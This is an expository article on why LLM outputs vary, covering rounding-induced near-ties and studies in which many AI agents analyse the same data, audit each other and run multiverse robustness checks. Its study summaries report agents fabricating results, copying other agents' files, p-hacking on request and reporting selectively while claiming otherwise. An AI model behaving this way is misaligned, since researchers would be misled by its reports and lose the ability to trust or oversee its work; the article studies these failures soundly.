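Unlike Higham's definition, this one uses absolute rather than relative changes and covers one direction at a time instead of the worst case. The team tested Llama-3.1-8B on 100 prompts from each of two datasets and GPT-OSS-20B on only 10 from each. Both models, with 8 and 20 billion parameters, are small compared with the one in the Feynman experiment.

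They found three regimes, depending on the size of the nudge:

- **Constant.** Rounding wipes out the smallest nudges, and the output stays the same to the last bit.
- **Chaotic.** Slightly larger nudges sometimes survive rounding, and the early layers then either amplify them or remove them completely. How far the output moves has little to do with the direction of the nudge.
- **Signal-dominated.** With nudges of around 0.1, the real change in the input outweighs the rounding error, and the output moves more in some directions than in others, as calculus predicts.

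The measured effects are milder than the word "chaotic" suggests. For Llama on one of the datasets, the ratio of output change to ε averaged nearly 9 million, but the median was zero. Most nudges did nothing, and a few caused a small jump that gave a huge ratio because ε was tiny. The output never drifted by more than 0.015, and the average gap between the top two token scores hardly narrowed.

The tiny nudges did change the chosen token at near-ties. Islam and colleagues took the prompt "The capital of France is", which normally has one clearly most likely next token, and altered its embedding until two tokens were almost equally likely. They then applied grids of nudges no larger than 0.00000001 in each of two directions. The chosen token differed between neighboring points about 16% of the time, and each grid broke up into roughly 800 separate regions. Because they created the near-tie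 deliberately, the experiment does not measure how often ties occur. They also suggest that rounding explains why systems of several cooperating AI agents fail on 23% to 31% of tasks, but they did not test this, and such systems can fail for many other reasons.

Another experiment comes close to the distinction numerical analysts draw between a problem and the method used to solve it. For the prompt about France, the model's equations give a directional condition number of 615 in the most sensitive direction. A single measurement gave more than 900, but averaging 100 measurements, each with a little random noise added, gave an estimate near 600. Rounding caused the excess, and the remaining 600 or so is the sensitivity of the model itself, which better arithmetic would not remove.

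### Where the analogy breaks down

A condition number compares the sizes of two changes, and Higham points out that its value depends on how those sizes are measured. Systems of equations have several standard measures, but there is no agreed distance between two questions. Counting changed words doesn't work, as the example of "mistake" and "negligence" showed. Islam and colleagues avoided the difficulty by measuring distance between embeddings. But two typed questions can't differ by as little as a ten-billionth, and a distance learned by one model may not match what people consider a small change. Studies of rewording therefore usually count how many answers change.

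Many answers are also discrete. When the input changes slightly, the year a model gives for a treaty either stays the same or jumps to another year. By the formal definition, the condition number is then zero almost everywhere and infinite at the jumps. *Condition Numbers*, a set of university notes, uses a function at a jump as its example of an extremely ill-conditioned problem. The distance to the nearest jump is a more useful measure, and the gap between the top two tokens provides it.

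That gap, however, describes only one token. The Feynman answers split at a near-tie between two correct descriptions of the same birthplace, but a near-tie in an AI analyst's output can change the result. Suppose the analyst is writing code for the reading course and must choose how many standard deviations from the mean a student's score can be before the code discards it. If "2" and "3" are almost equally likely, rounding could decide whether the p-value is 0.03 or 0.09. Finding out how secure a conclusion is requires collecting many complete answers and counting how many reach it.

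The most serious failure of the analogy concerns what counts as the right answer. In numerical analysis, reducing rounding error makes a result more accurate, because exact arithmetic on exact data would give the true solution. Exact arithmetic in a language model gives that model's exact output, which may be false. When Cooper and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B with their fixed order of additions, its text for each MATH500 problem was identical on all three GPUs. It solved 87.2% of the problems and got the same 64 wrong every time.

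Making a model more repeatable can even lower its accuracy. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained small models to leave wider gaps between their top two tokens, regardless of which token was correct. This cut flips by 35% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. Repeatability also makes near-ties harder to notice. Someone who asks a repeatable system about Feynman sees one answer, with no hint that slightly different rounding could have produced another. Auditors and software testers have good reasons to want an exact replay, so *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), whose subtitle begins "Why Deterministic Inference Kills", goes too far in objecting to repeatable outputs altogether. But an exact replay only shows what the system did, not whether stable answers tend to be correct.

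The distinction between a sensitive problem and an unstable method is still useful. If a patient's symptoms fit two causes of a fever equally well, any careful doctor or good AI system could waver between them. The remedy is a blood test, or a question that asks for the probability of each cause. If the symptoms clearly point to one cause and the AI still wavers, the remedy is a better model. Numerical analysts can check which situation they are in by putting x = 0 and y = 1 back into the equations and seeing that the answer doesn't fit. AI conclusions usually lack such a check. One is available when an AI system solves an equation or writes a program that comes with tests, but not when it diagnoses a fever or advises someone on an elderly parent's care.

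Rounding also affects how to test an AI system for other kinds of sensitivity. If identical requests already produce different answers, a change after rewording the question may have nothing to do with the wording. A tester should therefore first repeat the request unchanged, as Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty did before they compared batch sizes. Even with this check, a test can miss an effect if it covers too few text lengths. With one model, they found that batch size affected more than half the steps for texts of 256 tokens but none for texts of 512 tokens, because of how the software arranged the sums. A test of only the longer texts would have found no problem.

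Agents have other sources of variation that no change to the arithmetic can remove. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists live databases, changing web pages, timeouts and the material the software adds to a prompt. This last source nearly misled Cooper and colleagues. The standard prompt format for one of their models includes the current date, so the prompt changed when tests ran past midnight. For up to 37.6% of prompts, the answers then differed between GPUs in a way that looked like rounding error. The differences disappeared once the team used the same date in every prompt.

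## AI analysts given the same data and hypothesis

AI analysts largely remove the limit of about 500 people that constrained Aczel and colleagues. A run costs a few dollars and starts with no memory of earlier runs, so researchers can repeat a many-analysts study hundreds or thousands of times. These studies also matter to working scientists, because a scientist who runs an AI agent once sees only one of the results it could have produced. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 social scientists, found that 20% had adopted agents that write and run analysis code.

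### Ten runs of the same prompt

The simplest experiment is to repeat the same analysis without changing anything between runs. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, asked six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to analyze twelve years of public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada. The models had to merge the yearly files, identify reappointments, calculate each department's annual reappointment rate, and regress that rate on the department's total appointments. Cui and Alexander combined the six models with two prompting styles and four temperatures, and ran each of the 48 combinations ten times.

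Runs with identical settings often gave different slopes, some positive and some negative, and even a temperature of zero did not guarantee a repeatable result. The estimates formed distinct clusters, which suggests that the differences came from a few influential choices rather than noise. The prompts resembled a manager's instructions to a junior analyst and left open some choices that determined which rows the regression included, such as how to sort the records and what to do with missing department names.

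In most runs the slope was small compared with its standard error, as it was in the human analysis that Cui and Alexander used for comparison. An estimate that close to zero changes sign easily, so most runs supported the same conclusion despite the changes of sign, that the data show no clear relationship. A few runs produced a statistically significant slope, and someone who got only one of those would have reported a finding that most other runs contradict. Cui and Alexander recommend several independent runs, with models from at least two providers. Their models wrote the code in one attempt, without seeing any output, so an agent that can inspect its results and correct mistakes might do better or worse.

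### Nearly 5,000 runs and an AI auditor

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tested agents of that kind. Each AI analyst received a dataset, a hypothesis and an exact estimand, and had up to an hour to explore the data and write code. It then reported an estimate, a confidence interval, a p-value and a verdict on whether its analysis supported the hypothesis. The team used two Claude models and two models from the Chinese Qwen3 family on three datasets:

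- the soccer data on red cards and skin tone
- a randomized trial of whether AI tools lengthen the time programmers need for a task
- American election surveys, with the hypothesis that people who watch more television news hold policy positions closer to their declared ideology.

Auspurg and Brüderl objected that analysts disagree because they answer different questions. Supplying the estimand addresses part of that objection, but the AI analysts still disagreed. In the election surveys, their estimates ranged from negative to positive, and the analysts differed in how many covariates they included, which type of regression they used, and how they calculated standard errors and combined survey years. Even an exact estimand can leave room for interpretation. For the red cards, it was an "adjusted" difference in risk, and the analyst still had to decide what to adjust for.

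In pilot runs, some AI analysts wrote confident reports of results they had never computed, and others recalled the published red-card findings from their training data instead of analyzing the file. Recall is particularly misleading in a study of how much results vary, because analysts that remember the same article will agree closely without having learned anything from the data. Bertran and colleagues therefore included datasets the models were less likely to know, such as the recent programming trial, and also reversed the direction of that trial's hypothesis.

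They then had another AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, audit the runs. It was told to act as a critical journal reviewer and check each report against the full record of the run, including the code and its output. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed. Under neutral instructions, the auditor rejected 23% for faults such as invented output, the wrong estimand or missing measures of uncertainty.

Under neutral instructions, the auditor rejected 5% of analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 29% of those by Qwen3 Coder. The auditor was also Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap could reflect better analyses, leniency towards work like its own, or both. In just under 1% of analyses, the analyst confused the direction of the effect, for example by declaring support for the hypothesis when the estimate pointed the other way. The auditor did not consistently notice these errors, and Bertran and colleagues corrected the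 verdicts with a simple program that compared the signs.

### 150 agents and six market questions

The pilot study in *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) makes it easier to see where the disagreement comes from. Gao and Xiao gave 150 agents ten years of trades and price quotes for a large American stock-market fund, about 7 billion rows. The agents were copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with 100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6. Each agent estimated how six features of the market had changed per year, following the design of Menkveld and colleagues' finance study.

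The table shows the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the estimates, and the single fork that best predicted them.

| Feature of the market | Median change per year | Interquartile range (points) | Most influential fork | Variance it explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | 5.84% | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Quoted spread (gap between buying and selling prices) | −6.21% | 0.43 | Logarithm or raw value | 88% |
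| Price impact (how far a trade moves the price) | −10.31% | 10.34 | Type of measure | 62% |
| Volatility | 3.08% | 0.54 | Logarithm or raw value | 21% |
| Market efficiency | −0.06% | 2.43 | Absolute or signed value | 17% |
| Realized spread (a dealer's gain after the price has moved) | 4.75% | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |

A single fork explained most of the variance in three of the six features. In the other three, no single fork explained more than about a fifth.

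The agents disagreed about trading volume because the question didn't specify what "volume" meant. Agents that counted dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Within each group, the interquartile range was at most 0.25 points. Both answers can be right, because the fund's price rose and people traded fewer but more expensive shares. The range of 10.69 points therefore gives almost no information about uncertainty in the data.

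The agents' analyses of market efficiency differed in a subtler way. Many agents measured efficiency by autocorrelation, the correlation between successive price changes, which should be near zero in an efficient market. Those that used its absolute value found a median rise of 1.6% a year, while those that kept the sign found a fall of 0.6%. The two measures are not obviously equivalent, since a market becomes less efficient when its signed autocorrelation falls from zero to a negative number.

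Gao and Xiao then tried two ways of bringing the agents' estimates closer together. First, AI reviewers commented on every report and the agents revised their work. Although 42% of the agents changed a measure, the interquartile range of the estimates stayed almost the same for all six features. Of all the estimates, 28% moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it.

In the final stage, each agent saw the five top-rated reports. Among agents that converged on the same type of measure, the interquartile range fell by 80% to 99%. Most of this was imitation. For market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the measure in the top-rated reports. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had measured it in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars. If the agents had been responding to a good argument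 for one measure, they would have switched in one direction. Because agents still used both measures, the range across all the agents did not always shrink.

Even the independence of the first stage required precautions. In trial runs without isolated workspaces, agents found other agents' files and copied them.

### Fewer paths than human analysts

Different AI models also tend to favor different methods. For market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents chose autocorrelation, while every Opus agent chose the variance ratio. Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with 35 agents from OpenAI's Codex. For trading volume, 34 of them counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents, and the interquartile range was 1.7 points among the Codex agents and 10.7 among the Claude agents. Someone who had run only Codex would have seen near-unanimity, even though the question was just as vague.

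All 150 Claude agents estimated change by fitting a trend line. In the human study, 58% of teams instead averaged the relative changes from one period to the next. Gao and Xiao concede that the wording of their instructions may have favored a trend line. That explanation works less well for *AI “Errors”* (2026), in which Huang, Menkveld and Yu gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the same six hypotheses and project materials as the 164 human teams. They compared 158 AI runs with the teams' work. The table shows some of the choices for the hypothesis about market efficiency.

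| Choice | Human teams | AI runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted a trend line | 36% | 100% |
| Averaged relative changes | 58% | 0% |
| Trimmed or capped outliers | 34% | 0% |
| Removed the opening or closing of the trading day | 24% | 0% |
| Analyzed daily data | 32% | 1% |

GPT-5.2 may not have cleaned the data because it could not see them. The trading data were confidential, so it received only a description of them, wrote the code, and saw an error message if the code failed. A human analyst could look at the trades and notice an odd value. The lack of access is a weaker explanation for the choice of trend line, which does not require looking at the data.

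The AI estimates were less dispersed than the human ones, but how much less depends on the measure. The middle 80% of estimates covered a narrower range for the AI runs on five of the six hypotheses, but the middle half was narrower on only three. The difference was clearest in the extremes. For market efficiency, human estimates ranged from −171% to more than 74,000% a year, and AI estimates from −6.6% to 213%. Some of the human spread came from compounding average daily changes over a whole year, a mistake that can greatly distort an estimate and that the AI runs avoided. Huang and colleagues therefore use "AI error" to mean any departure from the human distribution, without assuming that the humans were right.

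To compare the choices alone, Huang and colleagues matched every human and AI analysis to the nearest path on a common grid of specifications. There, the middle half of the AI estimates covered a narrower range than the middle half of the human estimates for all six hypotheses, and for two of them its width was zero. On the more complex hypotheses, the AI median also differed from the human median. More runs of the same model would not have revealed this, because they locate the center of the model's own distribution more precisely but give no information about paths the model never takes. A narrow spread can therefore understate how much the conclusion depends on the analysis.

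Recall of the human study could also narrow the spread, since the study was public before OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Huang and colleagues gave the model the first halves of several paragraphs from the published article, and it could not reproduce the rest. This makes word-for-word memory unlikely, but the model may still have retained the article's findings.

Other evidence suggests that AI analysts can be at least as varied as people. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex, with newer language models, 20 times each on the data about immigration and social policy. Claude Code fitted an average of 53 statistical models per run and Codex 18, compared with about 16 per team in a random sample of 20 human teams. None of the roughly 857,000 pairs of statistical models from different groups matched on all 174 recorded decisions.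 In all three groups, most estimates were compatible with zero. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched human diversity and Claude Code exceeded it.

That conclusion gives Codex too much credit. Two of its statistical models typically shared 70% of the decisions that appeared in either one, compared with about 45% for two human models or two Claude Code models. Both agents also varied the sample of countries less than the human teams did. In its main analysis, Claude Code regularly put the share of immigrants and the change in that share into the same regression, which no sampled human team did. AI analysts' choices are therefore not simply a subset of human ones, and how narrow they are depends on the AI model, the task and which choices one counts.

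### Neutral and pressured instructions

With AI analysts, an experimenter can keep the model, data, hypothesis and estimand fixed, change only the instructions, and attribute any systematic difference in the results to the instructions. Experimenters can't randomly assign beliefs to human analysts, so Silberzahn and colleagues could only check whether team leaders who already expected an effect tended to find a larger one, and those leaders may have differed in other ways too.

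Bertran and colleagues did this with five personas, or roles that the prompt assigned to the analyst.

| Persona | Instructions | Runs the auditor rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | You suspect that the hypothesis is false | 21% |
| Standard | Neutral | 23% |
| Positive | You are convinced that the hypothesis is true | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search for the defensible analysis that most favors the hypothesis | 53% |
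| Strong confirmation-seeking | The same, but keep this out of the report and achieve it at any cost | 57% |

The last two prompts contained instructions to p-hack, which means trying analyses until one gives the desired result. The analyst was to search widely through models, subgroups and cleaning rules and present the most favorable defensible result as the main one. Both prompts prohibited inventing data, though the strongest version also included the sentence "I DONT CARE HOW".

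On all three datasets, the negative persona had the lowest share of runs supporting the hypothesis, and the strong confirmation-seeking persona had the highest. The gap was 34 percentage points for the election surveys and 66 for the programming trial. Belief alone had much less effect, since the positive and negative personas differed only modestly. The auditor's rejections narrowed the differences between personas but did not remove them, and 43% of the runs under the strongest pressure passed the audit.

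Alizadeh and colleagues also found that the average estimate hardly changed for either agent when the prompt described the agent as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 out of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 out of 20 for Codex, but these increases could easily be due to chance.

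Alizadeh and colleagues also explicitly asked both agents to try alternative defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code then supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, and Codex did in 5, up from 3. Yet the distribution of Claude Code's estimates barely changed, so the researchers conclude that the bias lay in interpretation, not estimation.

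This depends partly on what they counted. They pooled every model an agent fitted, while Bertran and colleagues recorded only each analyst's main result. Suppose an agent fits the same 50 models it would have fitted anyway, but bases its conclusion on the three that suit the user. The pooled estimates stay the same, but the agent has still reported selectively. The p-values in the red-card data and the programming trial did fall under pressure, as one would expect if the main result came from such a search. To detect selective reporting, a reader needs the full list of models as well as the reported one.

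A decision rule written before the analysis gives little protection against this if the agent writes it after receiving the biased request. Alizadeh and colleagues blame much of Claude Code's shift on missing rules, because 12 of its 20 plans under pressure gave no criterion for support, compared with 9 of 20 under neutral instructions. But by their counts, missing rules cannot be the whole explanation. Even if all 12 runs without a rule under pressure supported the hypothesis, at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must have done so too, while none of the 11 runs with a rule did under neutral instructions.

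*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) separates an analyst's ability to find the truth from their integrity, which fails when something other than evidence shapes the conclusion. A more capable model may make fewer coding errors and still comply with a request to cherry-pick. The request need not be so blunt. According to Bertran and colleagues, a working paper by Asher and colleagues, *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, showed that models can tailor their conclusions to what a researcher seems to prefer.

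Because researchers can control AI analysts, they can also run other experiments. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the documented method of one human team from the red-card study and let them deviate where they saw good reason. The AI analysts' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the details missing from the team's report mattered little. Researchers could also use AI analysts to measure how much disagreement comes from vague questions, a study that would otherwise require a great many human analysts.

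The results would apply to AI analysts, however, and not necessarily to people. In the immigration study, human teams with strong anti-immigration views reported slightly more negative estimates than neutral teams and tended to make particular choices of data and model. Agents prompted with the same belief did not reproduce this pattern.

### Text scores that depend on the model

Researchers also use language models to turn text into numbers before an analysis begins, for instance by scoring how optimistic a company's managers sound. The choice of model is then a fork in the analysis, even if a human does everything else. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, asked seven models from different companies to score 1,946 earnings calls, in which managers answer analysts' questions about the company's results. All the models received the same definitions and scales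 for 13 measures and ran at a temperature of zero.

On average, the correlation between two models' rankings of the calls was 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment but 0.32 for integrity, a component of corporate culture. The correlation fell to 0.23 when Boustanifar and Mansouri used a more exact definition, asking the models to count specific words, such as names, dates and amounts of money, and divide by the length of the text. Counting has a right answer, so ambiguity in the concept can't be the only source of disagreement.

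The differences sometimes changed a study's conclusion. Boustanifar and Mansouri related each model's scores to the company's stock return around the call, using the same regression for each model. For sentiment, all seven models gave a positive and significant relationship, although its size varied considerably. For climate risk, the coefficients ranged from −0.4 to +0.2, and only one model's scores gave a significant result.

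Averaging the seven models helps more with rankings than with levels. Boustanifar and Mansouri split the variance of the scores into three parts: differences between calls on which the models agree (C), differences in how high each model scores overall (M), and the remaining disagreement about particular calls (E). The reliability of a seven-model average is then

for rankings: C / (C + E/7)
for levels: C / (C + M/7 + E/7)

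The first formula omits M because a model that scores every call too high does not change their order. For integrity, C is 13% of the variance, and the reported reliabilities imply that M is about 58% and E about 29%. The ranking therefore has a reliability of 13/(13 + 4.1), or 0.76, and the levels have a reliability of 13/(13 + 8.3 + 4.1), or 0.51. Of the 13 measures, ten met the demanding standard of 0.80 for rankings and five met it for levels. Both formulas measure agreement with the models' shared signal, so a misreading common to all seven models would count as reliable.

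Boustanifar and Mansouri found no sign that disagreement between models identifies truly ambiguous calls. Calls on which the models disagreed were not followed by more disagreement among financial analysts or by unusual trading. Restricting the comparison to scores the models rated as high-confidence did not increase agreement. Newer and more capable models disagreed less, but substantial disagreement remained.

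The dependence on the model also creates an opportunity for p-hacking. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026) warn that a researcher can adjust the prompt, the sampling settings or the output format until the scores give the desired result. They propose that researchers preregister their analysis for the next model, since nobody can tune a prompt to a model that does not yet exist. The registration would also have to name the company releasing the model; otherwise, the researcher could wait for several new models and choose among them.

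## Robustness checks carried out by AI agents

Most of the 150 agents in Gao and Xiao's pilot study found the same few forks, so running more agents is an inefficient way to find out which choices matter. In the main part of their work, one agent listed the forks in a published study and other agents tested them. AI does nearly all the work in the resulting multiverse analysis, including judging which analyses are defensible.

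### From a published study to a grid

The process starts from the study's released data and code. An agent records the main claim and the table that reports it, and a human checks this record. Another agent then tries to reproduce the main estimate, and the process stops if the result differs from the published one by more than 15%. The multiverse analysis takes four steps, each carried out by a different agent.

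1. **List the forks.** The agent reads the data and code and writes down every option a researcher could plausibly choose, including options it suspects are wrong. It found between 138 and 266 options per study.
2. **Rate the options.** A second agent rates each option valid, questionable or invalid. A valid option must fit the study's claim, be statistically sound and not duplicate another option. The agent then picks the four to eight forks it considers most consequential, combines their options into a grid, and fixes the method for calculating p-values. Nobody has estimated any alternative specification at this point.
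3. **Run the grid.** A third agent writes and runs the code.
4. **Review the code.** A fourth agent compares the code with the planned grid and recomputes a few random specifications. It sends serious errors back for repair.

The second step is meant to keep non-equivalent analyses out of the grid. Across ten studies, the rating agents rejected 281 of 1,857 options. The code reviewers found five errors that made results untrustworthy and about 40 other major errors. In one case, an agent had labeled a shuffling procedure a randomization test, but the procedure was invalid and would still have produced plausible numbers.

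### Ten papers and 1,755 estimates

Gao and Xiao applied the process to ten papers from a leading management journal, labeling the papers A to J to protect their authors. The agents produced 1,755 estimates. The table shows how many had the same sign as the published result, and how many of those also had a p-value below 0.05 under the method the rating agent had fixed.

| Paper | Kept the published sign | Also significant |
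|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% |
| B | 72% | 9% |
| C | 95% | 3% |
| D, first outcome | 99% | 78% |
| D, second outcome | 40% | 7% |
| E | 22% | 0% |
| F, main analysis | 100% | 67% |
| F, secondary analysis | 68% | 20% |
| G | 95% | 17% |
| H | 77% | 0% |
| I | 64% | 10% |
| J | 93% | 47% |

Estimates usually kept their sign but often lost statistical significance. Much of the loss came from how the agents calculated p-values. In Paper C, whole regions received the treatment, but the paper calculated standard errors as if smaller units within a region gave independent evidence. Correcting this raised the p-value of the paper's own specification from below 0.001 to 0.15, although the estimates across the grid were about as large as the published one.

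Papers A and E show how different the results can be. Paper A studied a policy change that took effect on a single date. The direction of the effect looks robust, but the claim of significance is fragile. All 216 specifications gave a positive effect, though the typical estimate was half the published one once the agents dropped control variables measured after the change. Significance depended mainly on how the outcome was defined. With the paper's definition, 58% of the distinct estimates were significant, compared with 2% under an alternative.

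Paper E compared groups that adopted a policy at different times. Its published estimate came entirely from comparisons with groups that had already adopted the policy, and the policy may still have been changing those groups' outcomes. Without those comparisons, 78% of 108 specifications had the opposite sign. Only one of them was significant, so the data do not show an effect in either direction.

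Paper J shows why the last column shouldn't be read as a score. Nearly half of its specifications (91) were significant, but 90 of these also showed an "effect" before the treatment had happened.

The ten assessments cost $553 in total, with a median of $56 and about three hours of agent time per paper. Gao and Xiao chose only five of the papers at random, so the table doesn't show how common fragile findings are.

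### More than 300 finance papers

*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) used a similar process on a much larger scale. It examined 324 papers that reuse 13 natural experiments, which are events such as a rule change that affects some firms and not others. Of these, 306 claim an effect in a particular direction. The agents estimated 59,106 specifications for those 306 papers. A specification supported a paper's claim if its estimate had the same sign as the published one and a p-value below 0.10.

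On average, 25% of a paper's specifications supported its claim. Another 43% had the published sign but were not significant, and about 32% had the opposite sign. Twelve claims held in every specification. In 50 of the 306 papers, a single choice decided the result, meaning the claim held in at least half of the specifications under one option and in at most a tenth under another.

A low share such as 25% does not establish that a claim is false, as Gao and Xiao themselves say. A real effect can produce a low share when there is too little data to show it reliably. The reading course would also score 25%, since three of its twelve p-values are below 0.10, yet the course group was ahead in every specification.

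Missing data probably also explains part of the low average. The agents found the authors' data for only eight of the 324 papers and had to rebuild the rest from databases and the papers' descriptions. They reproduced 42% of the main estimates overall, but 15 of 18 when they had the authors' data or code. Average support was 41% for claims they could reproduce and 14% for the others.

The reproduced claims are therefore the better guide to how much analytic choices matter. For 114 of them, the agents could identify the paper's own specification in the grid. That specification supported the claim in only 81% of cases, mainly because the agents often used a stricter method for p-values than the original analysis did. Support fell to 64% when one choice was changed and to 47% when three or more were. Conventional robustness tables usually change one choice at a time, so they can make a finding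 look more robust than it is.

Gao and Xiao state two main limits. They ran each paper once, with a single agent rating the options, so they do not know how much the results would change in another run. Most of the papers were also probably in the models' training data, and the study did not test whether an agent was analyzing a paper or recalling it.

The rating agent may have been too harsh on the papers' authors, since it excluded at least one of their own options in 259 papers. Restoring these options raised average support only from 23% to 26%, so harsh ratings do not explain most of the low support. This check can't reveal forks that the agents never listed.

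### Who checks the checker

A report by AI agents that a finding is fragile is itself an AI conclusion. It depends on which analytic choices one agent thought of and how another rated them. A second set of agents could check the first, but their verdict would depend on their own lists and ratings, as would the verdict of any later set.

Gao and Xiao first ran all ten assessments with Claude models, then repeated them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two runs reached the same overall conclusion for six papers. For Paper I, the Claude agents allowed for different trends among the groups in all their specifications, 10% of which supported the claim. GPT-5.6 Sol never listed that adjustment, and 46% of its specifications supported the claim.

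The other three disagreements were about p-values. For the first outcome of Paper D, support fell from 78% to 0% because GPT-5.6 Sol judged that too few units had received the treatment for any p-value to be informative. For Paper H, support rose from 0% to 38%. Given changes this large, a percentage from one such run is not a stable measurement.

Several safeguards can limit the regress, though each leaves a gap. Fixing the analysis choices in advance prevents an agent from picking them for their results, but it doesn't make them right. The disagreements over Papers A, D and H all concerned methods that the agents had fixed before estimating anything. Later changes can also affect the result. One test for Paper A compared the real date of the policy with 172 false dates. The reviewing agent noticed that many false dates were so close to the real one that the policy's true effect could distort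 the comparison, and the false dates were moved further away. The correction was sensible, but it changed the result from not significant (p = 0.09 or 0.12) to significant (p = 0.035).

Separating the duties among agents works well against slips, such as the mislabeled test, but less well against a mistaken belief about statistics that the agents share. A shared mistake is a real possibility when the agents are all versions of one company's model.

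Using differently built models helps with missing forks. Gao and Xiao recommend pooling the lists from several models, which would have shown both rating agents the trend adjustment for Paper I. In the cases they observed, a missing fork always made the verdict more lenient, but leaving out an option that favors the claim would make the verdict harsher. The longer list still has to be rated, and the two models gave the same rating to 66% of the options that could be matched. Their ratings agreed less on what to measure and on whom than on estimation methods.

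### Human judgement, one fork at a time

*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) leaves decisions about validity to people and uses AI to make them manageable. The system reads the code and reports of many finished analyses and identifies the forks from what the analysts did, without a list written beforehand. It treats two options as alternatives at the same fork if a competent analyst could not use both in one script.

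They applied it to 204 of the red-card analyses from Bertran and colleagues and to 19 analyses by the original human teams. This produced 317 forks with 777 options. Only 17 forks were both common and contested. Balaji and colleagues measured how contested a fork was by its effective number of options:

effective options = 1 / (sum of the squared shares of each option)

A fork has a value of 2 if analysts split evenly between two options, and 1.1 if they split 95 to 5. To count as contested, a fork needed a value above 1.5.

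Examining the code showed that about 60% of the most frequently visited decision points were missing from the prepared list that Bertran and colleagues had used to classify the same analyses. Between 7% and 9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report.

Balaji and colleagues' system also has people judge each option, and the decision then applies to every analysis that used it. The AI auditor in Bertran and colleagues' study passed or failed whole runs, so one bad step could disqualify an otherwise sound analysis. The system's display shows which forks contribute most to the variation in results but hides which way each option shifts the results, so reviewers can't reject an option because they dislike the answer it gives.

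The regress still applies to ForkSCOPE, because AI models draw the map that people review. When Balaji and colleagues repeated the last stage on identical input, the number of forks ranged from about 281 to 317. But all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached came out the same in two complete rebuilds, so the instability was mostly in rare forks. Changing the model roughly doubled another figure, the share of decisions missing from the reports. The team has not yet studied how well outside reviewers use the system.

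Experts also disagree about which specifications are valid, so human decisions do not guarantee a correct answer either. But a disagreement about one analytic choice is much easier to settle than one about a percentage. Readers can look at earlier data to check whether the groups were already on different trends before the treatment, but they cannot tell from the figures alone whether 10% or 46% is right for Paper I. An agent-built multiverse is therefore more trustworthy as a list of choices to examine than as a verdict. Some parts of the work, such as checking that the code reproduces the published estimate, need no further judgement.

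### Selective reporting when analyses are cheap

The low cost that makes these checks practical also helps anyone who wants a particular result. Suppose each run of an AI analyst on the reading scores picks one of the twelve specifications at random. Two of them are significant at the 0.05 level, so the chance of getting at least one significant result in ten runs is

1 − (10/12)¹⁰ = 0.84.

The search would cost around $30, based on the median cost of about $3 a run in the first stage of Gao and Xiao's pilot. Each analysis would be defensible on its own, so a reader who saw only the chosen one would find nothing wrong with it.

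*Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) points out that an AI assistant without memory between prompts will not mention specifications tried in earlier prompts, and that no record of them exists unless the analyst deliberately creates one.

Bertran and colleagues propose that researchers publish their prompts, as they publish code and data, and report the results of many analyses instead of one. Readers could then check whether the prompts told the agent to search for a favorable result, and whether the reported result is typical of the full set of runs. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists choices that researchers can exploit when their experiments use agents, including the model version, the number of runs and the rules for excluding runs. Fixing these choices in advance would make it harder to discard unwelcome runs.

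An agent's own account of what it did is not enough. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) found that agents were sometimes highly selective about results while claiming not to be. Some corrected their p-values or intervals for having run several analyses, but the corrections failed because the set of analyses they corrected for depended on the data. The proposed remedy is to run the agents repeatedly, estimate how they select results, and adjust for that selection. This assumes agents accurately report the analyses they run, which they did not always do in Bertran and colleagues' pilot runs.

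Records of individual runs can reveal selection that a summary would hide. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Code, told to favor a hypothesis about immigration, acknowledged that its conclusion depended on the choice of summary statistic. It then declared support for the hypothesis using a looser rule than the test its own main specification required.

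*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) introduces the m-value, which measures how extreme a reported result is among the analyses that AI agents produce for the same question. An m-value below 0.05 means that the result is among the most extreme 5%. In a study of immigration data by 42 human teams, 13.5% of the reported analyses were that extreme. Selective reporting could explain the excess over 5%, but the agents may also explore a narrower range of analyses than people do, which would make ordinary human analyses look extreme.

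Publishing everything also depends on honesty, since nobody can see the runs a researcher deleted. Disclosure rules have a discouraging record. *Vibe Econometrics* cites a study by He and Bu that found that 70% of journals had policies on disclosing AI use, but only 0.1% of papers published after 2023 explicitly disclosed using it. A journal that ran its own multiverse analysis on submitted data would not have to rely on the researcher's record. Gao and Xiao suggest this as a supplement to human referees, provided authors can challenge the results and journals protect unpublished data.

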